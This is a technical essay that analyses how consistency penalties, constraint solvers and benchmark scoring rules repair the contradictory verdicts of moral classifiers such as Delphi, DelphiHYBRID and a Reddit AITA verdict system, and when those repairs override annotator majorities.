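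Sometimes it isn't clear whether an edit should change the verdict. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports Delphi's verdicts on spending different sums on Christmas presents for one's own children. Spending $15 was reasonable, $15,000 and $15 million were okay, and $15 billion was wasteful. The article suggests that less privileged families may find this skewed in favour of the rich. A designer who treats the sum as a private matter would group all four cases and require the same verdict, while one who thinks extravagance is wrong would require the verdict to change at some point, perhaps well below $15 million. Delphi fails the first test because its verdict changes to wasteful at $15 billion, and the second because its verdict on $15 million is still okay.

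For the ETHICS benchmark, presented in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) collected over 130,000 examples of moral judgments, many in groups with nearly identical wording. For one task, crowd workers wrote two reasonable and two unreasonable claims about what somebody deserves, with only small differences in wording. For three of the benchmark's five parts, five other workers then relabelled each example, and the researchers kept it only if at least four of the five agreed.

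They wanted clear-cut cases, not dilemmas, and told workers to avoid divisive topics such as mercy killing. That should remove most conflicts between majorities before anyone has to repair them. But five people are a small sample. If five workers are drawn at random from a population that splits 60 to 40 on a question, at least four of them will agree about 42% of the time, and in about a fifth of those cases they will agree on the minority's answer. The filter therefore catches many contested questions but lets some through, a few of them labeled with the minority's answer.

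### All or nothing

In three parts of ETHICS (justice, deontology and virtue), a model gets credit for a group of examples only if it classifies all of them correctly, which makes guessing much less effective. Flipping a coin for each of four claims gets all four right with probability (1/2)⁴, or about 6.3%, which is the random baseline that Hendrycks and colleagues report for justice and deontology.

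Scoring by group also makes a decent model look poor. The best model tested, ALBERT-xxlarge, got 59.9% of the justice groups right on the normal test. If its errors were independent, that would take about 88% accuracy on single examples, because 0.88⁴ is about 0.60. On a harder test, with the easy examples removed, it got 38.2% of the groups right. Its average over all five parts was 71.0% on the normal test and 47.9% on the harder one. Like Gardner's figures, these results are too old to describe current models.

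But the all-or-nothing rule doesn't cover commonsense morality, the part of ETHICS most like a moral classifier's task. There, the model judges whether a narrator clearly did something wrong, and each scenario is scored separately. Workers wrote many of these scenarios in similar pairs, one wrong and one not, so each pair could have been scored together.

People still use the benchmark. Jiang and colleagues trained Delphi on some of its commonsense scenarios and tested it on other parts. But the idea of an answer key for morality has critics. *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems* (2026) calls the five categories ad hoc and builds on a psychological theory of values instead. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (LaCroix and Luccioni, 2022) argues that no benchmark can measure how ethical a system is, and that researchers should state whose values they are using. *EigenBench*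 (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025) uses no answer key, because reasonable judges may disagree about the correct label. It gives language models a written set of values and has them judge one another's responses.

The criticism is stronger when scores are all or nothing. Suppose the answer to one of the four claims in a group is contested, and the model's answer differs from the key's. The model then scores zero for the whole group, even if everyone agrees with its other three answers.

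### Two cases that must agree

A group score measures consistency, and a paired-case penalty trains for it. Suppose annotators judge two descriptions:

- "The nurse snooped through a patient's file." 90% call this wrong.
- "The nurse looked through a patient's file." 40% call this wrong.

The designer decides that these describe the same act and must get the same verdict. Let p be the model's probability of "wrong" for the first and q for the second. With squared errors as the task loss, the total is

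loss = (p − 0.9)² + (q − 0.4)² + λ(p − q)².

At the lowest point, the slope is zero in both directions, so

(p − 0.9) + λ(p − q) = 0 and (q − 0.4) − λ(p − q) = 0.

Adding the two equations gives p + q = 1.3, so the average stays at 0.65 for every λ. Subtracting the second from the first gives p − q = 0.5 / (1 + 2λ), so the gap shrinks as λ grows.

| λ | "Snooped" | "Looked" | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
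| 0 | 0.90 | 0.40 | wrong, not wrong |
| 1/3 | 0.80 | 0.50 | wrong, tie |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.57 | wrong, wrong |
| 10 | 0.66 | 0.64 | wrong, wrong |

Once λ exceeds 1/3, the model classifies both acts as wrong, overriding the 60% of annotators who said that looking through the file was not wrong. The median rule would do the same, because with 100 annotators per description, reversing the verdict on looking through the file adds 20 disagreements, while reversing the other verdict adds 80.

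The threshold equals the smaller margin divided by the difference between the two margins, which here is 20 / (80 − 20), or 1/3. If the shares had been 0.60 and 0.42, the margins would have been 20 and 16 and the threshold 4. So a designer who sets λ to 1 for a whole dataset will override the smaller majority in pairs with very different margins and leave the contradiction in place in pairs with similar margins.

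This depends on the two texts being true paraphrases, but some of the 60% may have thought that a nurse who "looked" through a file was just doing her job.

Now replace the shares with majority labels, 1 for "snooped" and 0 for "looked". The average is 0.5, and the outputs are

p = 0.5 + 0.5 / (1 + 2λ) and q = 0.5 − 0.5 / (1 + 2λ).

As λ increases, the two outputs approach 0.5 from opposite sides and never cross it. At λ = 10, they are 0.524 and 0.476, so the penalty has left the model with very low confidence about both acts without changing either verdict. In theory the verdicts still contradict each other at any finite λ, but when both outputs are this close to the cut-off, almost anything else in the training setup can push them to the same side.

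### What breaks the tie

The number of paraphrases influences the result, as it did under the median rule. Suppose a team writes three versions of the "looked" description, all labelled 0, and keeps one "snooped" version labelled 1. Under a strong penalty, all four outputs settle near the average label, 0.25, so the verdict is "not wrong" because "looked" appeared three times. With vote shares, repetition can override even the 90% majority. One description at 0.9 and five at 0.4 average 0.483, so all six come out as "not wrong".

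Many training methods also keep one side of the pair fixed. Zhu, Luo and Liu (2021), in *The Rich Get Richer*, describe methods in which a frozen copy of the model answers an altered version of a text, and training moves the answer to the original towards that target. Programmers call this stopping the gradient. If "snooped" is frozen, it stays at 0.9, and "looked" moves to (0.4 + 0.9λ) / (1 + λ), which passes one half at λ = 1/4. If "looked" is frozen, it stays at 0.4, and "snooped" falls below one half once λ exceeds 4. With majority labels, the other text takes the frozen text's verdict whenever λ is above 1. A programmer who treats one text as the original and the other as a variant, and freezes one for technical reasons, is therefore also choosing which majority verdict to override.

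The measure of difference can also change the verdict. Some designers replace the squared difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and depends on which of the two comes first. Suppose an unlabelled description has to match three frozen paraphrases whose probabilities of "wrong" are 0.99, 0.2 and 0.2. If the frozen probabilities come first in the formula, the best match is their average, 0.46, and the verdict is "not wrong". If the model's output comes first, the best match is found by averaging the log-odds, which gives a very confident answer more influence. That produces 0.65, and the verdict is "wrong".

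Designers may also use only confident answers as targets. With a threshold of 80%, the 0.9 for "snooped" qualifies. The 0.4 for "looked" doesn't, because it means the model is only 60% sure of "not wrong". The prediction for "looked" therefore moves towards the prediction for "snooped". Like the ranked rule, this favours larger majorities, but it gives the smaller majority no influence on the larger one. A further step, which Zhu and colleagues call sharpening, can round the target from 0.9 up to 1, so that it no longer reflects the 10% who disagreed.

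Correcting for class imbalance can also change how tied pairs are classified. If only a fifth of the labels in a dataset are "wrong", a common correction is to count each of them four times as heavily. The designer probably only wants to stop the model from ignoring the rarer label, but the task loss for a tied pair becomes 4(r − 1)² + r², where r is the shared output. This loss is lowest at r = 0.8, so every tied pair in the dataset now comes out as "wrong".

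None of these settings concerns morality, and engineers usually choose them to make training stable or accurate. Keeping the vote shares removes the exact tie, but as the paraphrase and frozen-side examples show, the settings can still determine which majority verdict the repair overrides.

### When agreement spreads a mistake

A paired-case penalty only compares the model's answers with each other, so it doesn't need human labels and is attractive when they are scarce. A designer can label a few hundred texts, collect thousands more without labels, and train the model to give the same answer to each unlabelled text and its altered copy. This is a form of semi-supervised learning.

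Zhu and colleagues showed that the benefits are unequal. On an unlabelled text, the model's own answer acts as a label. If the model already understands that kind of text, most of these labels are right and it improves. If it doesn't, the original and its copy settle on the same wrong answer. Zhu and colleagues measured this with a benefit ratio:

benefit ratio = (accuracy with unlabelled texts − accuracy without them) / (accuracy if every text had a label − accuracy without the unlabelled texts).

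A ratio of 1 means the unlabelled texts were as useful as labelled ones. A negative ratio means the unlabelled texts made the model worse.

In one experiment, Zhu and colleagues used online comments that people had labelled toxic or non-toxic, with a record of which groups each comment mentioned. With 400 labelled comments and no balancing of the groups, the ratio for non-toxic comments was 29% when they mentioned white people, −8% when they mentioned Black people and −14% when they mentioned Latino people. The model had become better at recognising non-toxic comments about white people and worse at recognising those about the other two groups. After Zhu and colleagues balanced the data and doubled the number of labelled comments, all eight ratios they reported were positive, ranging from 4% to 25%.

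The exact figures may be imprecise. Several are simple fractions, such as 2/7 and 1/13, which suggests they were calculated from small numbers of test comments. But Zhu and colleagues found the same pattern on other text and image datasets, and it has a simple explanation.

Suppose a moral classifier has seen few examples of workplace retaliation and mistakes it for ordinary management. Training it on unlabelled paraphrases could reduce its contradictions while making it classify retaliation as acceptable in every wording.

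### Swapping identity terms

The clearest test of a paired-case penalty on a task close to moral judgment comes from toxicity classifiers. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, began with a model that rated "Some people are gay" 98% likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" only 2% likely. Their remedy, counterfactual logit pairing, replaces the identity terms in a comment at random and penalizes any change in the model's raw score, or logit:

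total loss = task loss + λ × |logit for the comment − logit for the swapped version|.

The penalty uses the absolute difference, so it pulls the outputs together just as strongly when the gap is small. A squared penalty weakens as the outputs approach each other, so they never become equal at any finite λ. With the absolute penalty, they can. If the task loss is cross-entropy, for example, the two descriptions of the nurse both score 0.65 when λ reaches 0.25.

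Garg and colleagues trained on about 160,000 Wikipedia comments, using 35 identity terms for the swaps and holding out others for testing. They compared logit pairing with two simpler methods. One replaces identity terms with a single placeholder, and the other adds swapped comments to the training data with the original labels. The "gap" below is the average change in predicted probability from swapping the identity term in a short non-toxic comment.

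| Method | Gap, training terms | Gap, new terms | "Some people are gay" | "Some people are straight" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 0.140 | 0.091 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Placeholder | 0.000 | 0.090 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Swapped copies | 0.127 | 0.087 | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.076 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

Logit pairing nearly closed the gap for the terms in training, but it helped only a little with new ones. A standard measure of overall performance stayed between 0.962 and 0.964 for every method. The placeholder produced perfectly consistent but wrong verdicts, since at a cut-off of one half it marks both harmless sentences as toxic.

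Swapping an identity term should sometimes change the verdict. For example, "That's so gay" is a common insult, but "That's so straight" isn't. Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals and warn that forcing equal verdicts on them can harm the more vulnerable group. They compared the λ = 5 model with the original on toxic comments that contained identity terms. The new model missed 83 comments that the original had caught, and caught 20 that the original had missed. One author judged that 27 of the 83, about a third, involved asymmetric counterfactuals.

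Garg and colleagues expected asymmetric pairs to be rarer among non-toxic comments, so they also tried applying the penalty only to those. Contrary to their hopes, the gap on toxic comments still fell, from 0.241 to 0.029. The model represents each word as a list of numbers, and the training had made the lists for different identity terms very similar. When the lists for "gay" and "straight" are almost the same, the model can't easily treat the two words differently in an insult. A designer who pairs only the safe cases may therefore also override verdicts on unpaired ones.

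### "The same verdict" and "the same verdict, and it is yes"

Any shared answer, even a bad one, satisfies a penalty on differences between paired cases. Hendrycks and colleagues found that one of their models gave a 55% probability that advising Lauren to be sterilised "to improve the gene pool" was clearly wrong. Changing the name to Ruth lowered this to 46%. A paired-case penalty could bring both to about 50%, so that the model treated the two women equally but gave no clear verdict on the eugenic advice.

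A model that denied every right to everyone would pass a test for equal treatment. To catch such a model, a designer can specify the correct answer to each case as well as how the answers should relate. Jiang and colleagues did so when they tested Delphi on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They took 38 statements of rights, such as "{identity} have the right to equal pay", and filled in 213 identities, from women to homeless people to people from North Korea, which made 8,094 prompts. They assumed that everyone should have every right, so they counted any disagreement as an error.

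Delphi failed 1.3% of the prompts, or about 105. The failure rate was highest for identities based on socioeconomic status, at about 6%, and zero for gender and sexual orientation. Jiang and colleagues then trained an improved version, Delphi+, with extra data from Delphi's public website. They selected 78,131 user queries, many about race, gender or other identities, and showed them to annotators together with Delphi's answers. At least three annotators checked each answer and corrected it if they thought it was wrong. Delphi+ failed 0.7% of the prompts, or about 57.

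This improvement came from new labels, not from a consistency penalty. The designers chose which questions to ask, but the annotators chose the answers, so the training data didn't have to override anyone. (Another version, DelphiHYBRID, does impose the designers' rules on its answers.)

Changing the wording had a larger effect than retraining. When Jiang and colleagues changed "have the right" to "should have the right", the original Delphi's error rate fell from 1.3% to 0.2%, and that of Delphi+ fell from 0.7% to 0.1%. "Homeless people have the right to own property" can be a claim about what people deserve or about how the world treats them, and someone who denies it may be describing an injustice rather than approving of it. The designers assumed the first reading when they set "yes" as the correct answer.

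A designer who trains on fixed answers can override majority verdicts that a paired-case penalty would leave in place. Suppose only 30% of annotators agree that one group has a certain right, and only 20% agree that another group has it. Both majorities say no, so penalizing the difference between the two outputs changes neither verdict. If the designer instead adds a penalty of μ(1 − output)² for each group, where μ is a weight like λ, and the task loss is squared error, the first verdict flips to yes when μ passes 0.4 and the second when it passes 0.6. The designer may well be right to overrule both majorities, but the reason is a belief about human rights, since the two verdicts were already consistent.

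## Repairing verdicts with a constraint solver

A designer can also leave the trained model unchanged and repair its answers each time someone asks for a verdict. The usual tool is a constraint solver, a program that searches for the best combination of true and false values under a list of rules. DelphiHYBRID uses one to repair the answers of the Delphi classifier, and a system from 2026 uses one to turn the comments under Reddit posts into verdicts. Both systems use the solver for less logical reasoning than the name "constraint solver" suggests.

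### What a solver maximizes

The standard problem is MaxSAT (maximum satisfiability). The designer marks some rules as hard, which means the solver may never break them, and gives each of the others, called soft rules, a weight. The solver looks for the assignment that obeys all the hard rules and satisfies the greatest total weight of soft ones.

For the hundred annotators, the designer can make the rule that connects Harm, Intent and Wrong hard, and treat each of the 300 answers as a soft rule with a weight of 1. A set of verdicts then satisfies a total weight of 300 minus its disagreements with the annotators, so the solver returns the median rule's answer, "yes, no, no", and overrides the majority verdict on Intent. The designer can also make the connecting rule soft, with a weight v. Every consistent set then gains v, and the contradictory "yes, yes, no" wins if v is below 20, the margin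 on Intent. The weight v plays the same role as λ in training.

A designer who has only the classifier's probabilities can weight each answer by its log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of the opposite answer. Outputs of 0.66 for Harm, 0.60 for Intent and 0.30 for Wrong give weights of 0.66, 0.41 and 0.85, so the solver again reverses Intent, which has the lowest weight.

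The designer still determines which verdict the solver overrides, by choosing the weights and deciding which rules are hard.

### Delphi and the Norm Bank

Jiang and colleagues built Delphi on Unicorn, a version of Google's T5 language model with 11 billion parameters and extra training on common-sense questions. They then trained it on the Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million judgments about everyday situations. About 1.5 million come from the Social Chemistry dataset, 144,000 from Moral Stories, 28,000 from Social Bias Frames and 21,000 from ETHICS. The annotators were mostly educated, white crowd workers in the United States.

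Jiang and colleagues expanded their material to 1.7 million judgments by adding contexts to actions, turning statements into questions, and varying the punctuation and grammar. They also reversed judgments automatically. For example, they changed "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" to "it is rude to protect the feelings of others" and labelled the new statement as one to disagree with. This puts the rule about negation directly into the training data without overriding anyone's judgment.

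On held-out examples, Delphi's answers matched the crowd workers' labels 92.8% of the time, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4, now a very old model. But a model can match most labels and still contradict itself. In *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022) asked whether models trained on such labels learn any consistent principles.

*Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* repeats two contradictions that Delphi's designers reported. Delphi labelled torturing a cat in secret "cruel", but torturing one "if others don't see it" was "okay". It labelled genocide "wrong", but genocide was "okay" if it created jobs. The article attributes these contradictions to Delphi's poor ability to tell which details matter, rather than to learning from crowds. That seems right, because it is hard to imagine a majority of annotators approving of genocide if it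 created jobs. The contradictions are almost certainly the model's mistakes, so correcting them does not override anyone's judgement.

Jiang and colleagues justify a repair by appealing to the philosopher John Rawls. In 1951, Rawls proposed looking for patterns in many people's judgments of particular cases, which is roughly what Delphi does. By 1971 he thought principles should also correct the judgments, and that a person should keep adjusting both until they fit. This method is known as reflective equilibrium. DelphiHYBRID supplies principles but does only part of the adjusting. It can set a principle aside for one question, but it brings the same principle back unchanged for the next.

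### From a sentence to a graph

DelphiHYBRID turns each question into a graph in which each point (node) is a verdict of positive, neutral or negative, and each line (edge) joins two verdicts that conflict. The steps for "shooting a bear to save your child" are as follows.

1. A parser splits the sentence into "shooting a bear" and "save your child".
2. GPT-3 writes paraphrases, such as "defending your child by shooting a bear". Filters discard those that differ too much in length, change who does what, or don't mean the same as the original.
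3. Delphi judges the original sentence, each part and each paraphrase. Every answer becomes a node.
4. Symbolic rules based on Bernard Gert's ten moral principles, such as "do not kill" and "do not cause pain", supply more nodes.
5. The program adds an edge wherever two nodes conflict.
6. A solver decides which nodes to keep, and the most common verdict among the survivors is the final answer.

The final answer for the bear is neutral.

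In step 4, a rule such as "do not kill" can't be applied directly to a sentence, so a separate model called COMET first generates common-sense guesses about the event. It makes five guesses for each of eleven kinds of question, including what the person wanted and how other people would see them. For the bear, the guesses include "kills a bear" and "brave". DelphiHYBRID then counts the morally loaded words in the guesses and applies the rules to those counts. Under one rule, the verdict is probably neutral if the event suggests protecting life more strongly than it suggests killing.

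This gives the rule against killing an exception without anyone listing the cases that the exception covers. However, the exception applies when the right words appear often enough. Someone who shoots two harmless bears while shouting about protecting children could trigger it if COMET treated the shouted claim as true.

Jiang and colleagues coded some principles more than once. The graph for the bear example has two nodes for killing, one negative and the other neutral.

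### How many rules it takes to overrule Delphi

The solver gives every node i a variable xᵢ, which is 1 if it keeps the node and 0 if it drops it. Every edge between nodes i and j has a variable xᵢⱼ, which can be 1 unless the solver keeps both ends. The solver maximizes

Σ wᵢxᵢ + Σ xᵢⱼ, where xᵢⱼ ≤ 2 − xᵢ − xⱼ.

The first sum is the total weight of the nodes the solver keeps, and the second is the number of conflicts it avoids. Delphi's verdicts on the original sentence and each paraphrase have a weight of 3. Its verdicts on the parts have a weight of 1, and so do the rule nodes.

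In the simplest case, Delphi's verdict on the original sentence conflicts with k rule nodes that all agree with each other. The table shows the scores for three ways to resolve the conflict, where each score is the weight kept plus the conflicts avoided.

| Opposing rule nodes | Keep only Delphi's node | Keep every node | Keep only the rule nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 + 1 = 4 | 4 + 0 = 4 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
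| 2 | 3 + 2 = 5 | 5 + 0 = 5 | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| 3 | 3 + 3 = 6 | 6 + 0 = 6 | 3 + 3 = 6 |
| 4 | 3 + 4 = 7 | 7 + 0 = 7 | 4 + 4 = 8 |

The solver scores 3 + k if it keeps Delphi's node and 2k if it drops it. It therefore has to drop the node only when k is more than 3, and the two options tie when k is 3. If Delphi's weight were 5, overruling it would take more than five rule nodes. Jiang and colleagues chose the weights that worked best on their development data, so this tuning determined how many principles are needed to overrule Delphi.

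The solver counts nodes rather than principles, and designers can code one principle as several nodes. If an act violates only "do not kill", the solver need not drop Delphi's verdict when that principle has two nodes, but drops it when there are four. *An Empirical Investigation of Machines' Capabilities for Moral Judgment*, the page by Jiang, Hwang and colleagues that accompanies the code, attributes the number of nodes per principle to "engineering details", such as whether a rule applies to the whole event or to one part of it. Extra nodes can change the outcome, as repeated questions did with the median rule.

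Paraphrases also count, and each counts for more than a rule node. If Delphi gives the original sentence and one paraphrase the same verdict, the solver removes both verdicts only when more than six rule nodes conflict with them. With two paraphrases, it takes more than nine. Whether an act is condemned could therefore depend on how many of GPT-3's paraphrases passed the filters.

### Ties that the solver has to break

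The table also shows an odd tie under the objective as Jiang and colleagues print it. With one, two or three opposing nodes, keeping every node scores the same as keeping only Delphi's, because each added rule node gains its weight of 1 but loses 1 for the conflict it creates.

This affects the vote in the last step. With two opposing rule nodes, Delphi's verdict stands if the solver keeps only Delphi's node, but loses by two votes to one if it keeps all three. Both solutions score 5, so the objective doesn't determine which one the solver returns. Jiang and colleagues call the procedure deterministic, so the same graph presumably always gets the same answer, but that answer depends on how the solver breaks ties internally.

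A simple fix for these ties is to count each avoided conflict as 1.5. Against two opposing rule nodes, keeping only Delphi's node would then score 6, while keeping everything would still score 5. The threshold would stay at three rule nodes. An agreeing paraphrase also removes the ties, because each rule node then conflicts with two of Delphi's verdicts, and keeping it loses more points than it adds.

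Jiang and colleagues' most detailed example, "mass genocide for greater good", does not raise the problem. Delphi's verdict was neutral on the original phrase, negative on two paraphrases and on "mass genocide" alone, and positive on "achieve a greater good". Three principles supplied two nodes each, all six of them negative, and the final verdict was negative.

The original verdict conflicts with at least eight nodes there, but it can withstand only three conflicts. Coding each principle only once would still leave five. With no rules, the solver could keep Delphi's neutral verdict, but the verdicts on the two paraphrases would outvote it in the last step. So in this example, Delphi's answers to the paraphrases were enough to override the original verdict, and Gert's principles did not change the result.

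That is a good result for consistency, and it suggests that asking the same question several ways can catch many of Delphi's errors. It is weaker evidence for adding moral theory.

### Accuracy gained and lost

Jiang and colleagues tested DelphiHYBRID on a sample of the Norm Bank and on an adversarial set of morally charged questions that members of the public had typed into Delphi's website. Five annotators labelled each adversarial question by majority vote. DelphiHYBRID's accuracy was 3.7% higher than plain Delphi's on the adversarial questions and 2.0% lower on the Norm Bank sample.

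The gain is real but probably overstated, because Jiang and colleagues chose adversarial questions that Delphi tends to get wrong. Almost any system whose answers often differ from Delphi's will look better on such questions. People who edit contrast sets avoid looking at a model's answers for much the same reason. A fairer test would use equally charged questions chosen without regard to Delphi's answers.

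The loss in accuracy matters more for overrides, because Delphi learned to predict Norm Bank labels and a drop means that the repaired verdicts depart from those labels more often. The net figure also understates the number of changes. On 1,000 questions, a drop of two percentage points could mean that 20 right answers became wrong, or that 60 became wrong and 40 wrong ones became right. And since the scoring merges positive and neutral verdicts into one class, a change from "good" to "it's up to you" isn't counted.

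Jiang and colleagues consider the loss small compared with the benefit, because people can trace a verdict through the graph and change a rule they disagree with. This is an advantage over a logic loss, whose overrides are hidden in the model's parameters.

But the graph doesn't contain the votes. Delphi's verdict has a weight of 3 regardless of how divided the annotators were about similar cases or how low its confidence is. The same four rule nodes can override a verdict that nearly everybody shares as easily as one held by a bare majority. A designer who had the vote margins could use them to set the weights, as the median rule does.

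### Turning Reddit comments into evidence

The system from 2026 starts with people's arguments instead of a classifier's outputs. On the Reddit forum r/AmItheAsshole, posters describe a conflict from their own lives and ask who was to blame. Each commenter gives one of four verdicts: the poster is at fault, the poster is not at fault, everybody is, or nobody is. After 18 hours, a bot gives the post the verdict of the comment with the most upvotes.

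Munir, Rodoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Are You the A-hole?*, object that this rewards popularity and that quality should count instead. They took 600 contentious posts with at least 50 comments each, and had the language model GPT-5.1 read every top-level comment. For each one, it answered four yes/no questions:

- Did the poster cause harm?
- Did they intend it?
- Did they show empathy?
- Did they apologize?

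GPT-5.1 also scored the comment from 1 to 5 on justification, deliberation, ethical principle, fairness and freedom from bias. These scores determine how much the comment counts:

weight on Harm and Intent = (justification + deliberation) × freedom from bias

weight on Empathy and Apology = (ethical principle + fairness) × freedom from bias.

The idea behind having two weights is that someone can be good at establishing facts and bad at judging character. A comment that scores 4 for justification, 3 for deliberation and 4 for freedom from bias has a weight of 28 on Harm and Intent. If it scores only 2 for ethical principle and 3 for fairness, its weight on Empathy and Apology is 20. Weights can range from 2 to 50, so the best comment counts 25 times as much as the worst. (Munir and colleagues write that the lowest bias score halves a comment's weight. Compared with the highest score, it cuts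 the weight to a fifth.)

Z3, a solver from Microsoft, then selects one answer to each of the four questions, and a decision tree turns those answers into a verdict.

| Harm | Intent | Empathy or apology | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | either | either | not at fault |
| yes | yes | either | at fault |
| yes | no | at least one | nobody at fault |
| yes | no | neither | everybody at fault |

The last row is odd because its verdict puts the other person at fault regardless of what they did. Munir and colleagues admit this. Their system judges only the poster, so they use "everybody at fault" as a stand-in for negligence.

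### A solver with nothing to solve

Z3 receives four soft rules for each comment, one per question. Munir and colleagues state in an appendix that they add no hard constraints, which has a large consequence they don't discuss.

Each soft rule is about a single question. A comment that says the poster caused harm adds its weight only to "Harm", and no rule connects Harm to Intent, Empathy or Apology, so the best answer on Harm doesn't depend on the other three answers. Z3 can find it by adding up the weights on each side and picking the larger total. The whole optimization is four weighted majority votes, which don't require a constraint solver.

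The solver also can't find a contradiction, because it may always break a soft rule. All 16 possible sets of answers to the four yes/no questions are acceptable, so Z3 doesn't enforce the "global coherence" that Munir and colleagues credit it with. Their algorithm includes an error message for the case where no assignment satisfies the constraints, but that case can't arise.

The decision tree then derives the verdict from the premises, which makes the system a premise-based procedure with weighted votes. The calculation does not use the commenters' own verdicts.

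The method is also less resistant to crowds than Munir and colleagues suggest. They predict that the solver will side with one expert comment with a weight of 50 over ten low-quality comments with a weight of 5 each. But the ten comments also total 50, so the two sides tie, and an eleventh would outweigh the expert. Weighting increases the number of low-quality comments needed to override an expert, but a large enough group still can.

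If Munir and colleagues had let the commenters' own verdicts count and made the decision tree a hard constraint, the solver would have had conflicts to resolve. If the hundred annotators were commenters of equal weight, and "at fault" meant "wrong", the existing system would find the poster at fault, while this version would reverse Intent and clear the poster.

### Why the verdicts got stricter

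The solver's verdict differed from Reddit's on 372 of the 600 posts (62%), most often because it changed "not at fault" to "at fault". Munir and colleagues think these changes reveal a stricter moral truth that popularity had hidden. They suggest that posters leave out facts that make them look bad, that careful commenters notice the omissions, and that early sympathy for a poster influences later comments.

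Both things surely happen on Reddit, but a premise-based procedure would push verdicts toward "at fault" even if every comment were equally good. Suppose all the commenters accept that the poster is at fault exactly when there was harm and the harm was intended. Anyone who answers "at fault" then accepts both reasons. If a majority answers "at fault", a majority therefore accepts Harm and a majority accepts Intent, so the premise-based verdict is also "at fault". This means that voting on the reasons instead of the verdict can never clear someone the majority blamed.

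It can do the opposite, as with the hundred annotators, 70 of whom say the act was not wrong. The switch therefore changes verdicts in only one direction. This holds even when comments have different weights, as long as each comment has the same weight in both votes.

Real commenters don't all accept the tree's rules, which probably makes the shift larger. The tree has no branch for people who hurt someone on purpose but were entitled to. For example, a poster might refuse to lend his brother money, and a commenter might write, "He'll be hurt, and you knew he would be, but it's your money." The comment defends the poster, but if GPT-5.1 records it as harm and intent, it counts towards "at fault".

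Munir and colleagues might reply that their first rule covers this, because they interpret "no harm" as "no *unjustified* harm". The result then depends on whether GPT-5.1 classifies the harm as justified before it answers the question about harm. But people on a forum about who was to blame are mostly arguing about whether the harm was justified, so the language model's classifications would settle most of the dispute, comment by comment, before the solver started.

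Errors in reading the comments could add to the shift. When human reviewers checked GPT-5.1's readings of 400 comments, they accepted 81%. Another 10% lacked sufficient justification, and in 7% the model had attributed something to the wrong person. If a commenter writes that the poster's sister was deliberately cruel and the model assigns the cruelty to the poster, the comment counts as a vote for Harm and Intent, and mistakes like this don't cancel out as more comments are added.

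The explanation for a changed verdict can cite factors that had no effect on it. In one case, a poster had called someone a "creep" and slammed a door. Reddit's verdict was "not at fault", and the solver changed it to "at fault". Munir and colleagues explain that better comments had pointed out that the person was autistic, and that the poster had done avoidable harm and shown too little empathy. But once harm and intent are both "yes", the tree ignores empathy and apology, so neither more empathy nor an immediate apology would have changed the verdict.

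Because the code and data are public, anyone can easily test how much the quality scores contribute by setting every weight to 1 and running the system again. If most of the 372 changes remain, the premise-based procedure is responsible for them. If most disappear, Munir and colleagues' explanation becomes much more plausible.

### Whose majority the solver changed

For most of the 372 verdicts the solver changed, nobody knows whether the majority of commenters agreed with the original, although Munir and colleagues describe the changes as overturned majority verdicts. Their "majority label" is the verdict of the highest-scoring comment, because that is how the forum decides. A witty comment posted early can collect thousands of upvotes even if most commenters disagree with it. When the solver departs from the top comment's verdict, it may be overriding the majority of commenters or restoring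 their verdict.

This is more likely to matter because they selected posts that divided commenters. For each post, they multiplied the entropy of the commenters' verdicts, a measure of how evenly the verdicts are spread, by the share of comments that chose either "at fault" or "not at fault". They kept posts that scored above 0.9. If commenters use only those two verdicts, the larger side can't have more than about 68%. On posts this divided, the top comment could easily belong to the minority.

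But the score doesn't guarantee a close vote. Suppose 80% of commenters say "not at fault", 8% say "at fault", and 6% choose each of the other two verdicts. H is then about 1.04, and multiplying by 0.88 gives 0.91, so the post qualifies. Some of the 600 posts might have had lopsided majorities like this. Changing the verdict on those from "not at fault" to "at fault" would usually override most of the people who commented.

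Counting the verdicts in the comments would be enough to sort the changes into overrides and restorations. Munir and colleagues extracted those verdicts to select the posts, so the data already exist.

### What 43 out of 50 can support

Munir and colleagues also asked people to check the solver's verdicts on 50 posts, and they agreed with the solver on 43 (86%). The sample is small, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 74% to 93%.

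Munir and colleagues describe the 50 posts only as high-conflict, which is true of all 600, and don't say how many of the 50 verdicts the solver had changed. The 86% agreement would be impressive if it had changed all of them. In a random sample of 50, it would have changed about 31. Even if all seven disagreements were over changed verdicts, the reviewers would have backed the solver on 24 of the 31, or 77%, which would be decent evidence in its favour. But if the solver had changed only seven of the 50 verdicts, the reviewers could have rejected every change and agreement would still be 86%.

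Agreement of 86% is also surprising given how the posts were chosen. If a post divides commenters 60 to 40, a reviewer who thinks like them will agree with any given verdict at most 60% of the time. Either the reviewers differed systematically from the commenters, many of the posts were less divided than the selection suggests, or something drew the reviewers towards the solver's answer.

The reviewers may have been swayed by seeing the solver's final verdict. They didn't see Reddit's verdict or the solver's answers on harm, intent, empathy and apology, but Munir and colleagues don't say that the final verdict was also hidden. People who read a long, ambiguous story with a verdict attached may well find that verdict reasonable, and might have found the opposite one reasonable too.

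Three reviewers took part, but Munir and colleagues mention in their limitations that each post had only one review. They therefore couldn't measure how often two reviewers would agree, which is the figure most needed to interpret the 86%. They present the result only as a check that the solver's verdicts aren't merely quirks of the method. It offers some support for that, but it can't establish that the stricter verdicts are better.

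## Auditing the overridden verdicts

A repair usually leaves most verdicts unchanged, so an overall score for the repaired classifier mostly measures those verdicts. For example, the reviewers who agreed with 86% of the Reddit solver's verdicts may have seen few of the ones it had reversed. To judge a repair, reviewers need a list of the overridden verdicts so they can check them separately.

### The override record

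Suppose the median rule has reversed the hundred annotators' majority verdict on Intent. The designer would record it like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Did the person intend the harm? |
| Vote shares | 60% yes, 40% no |
| Margin | 20 |
| Final verdict | no |
| Direction | away from "wrong" |
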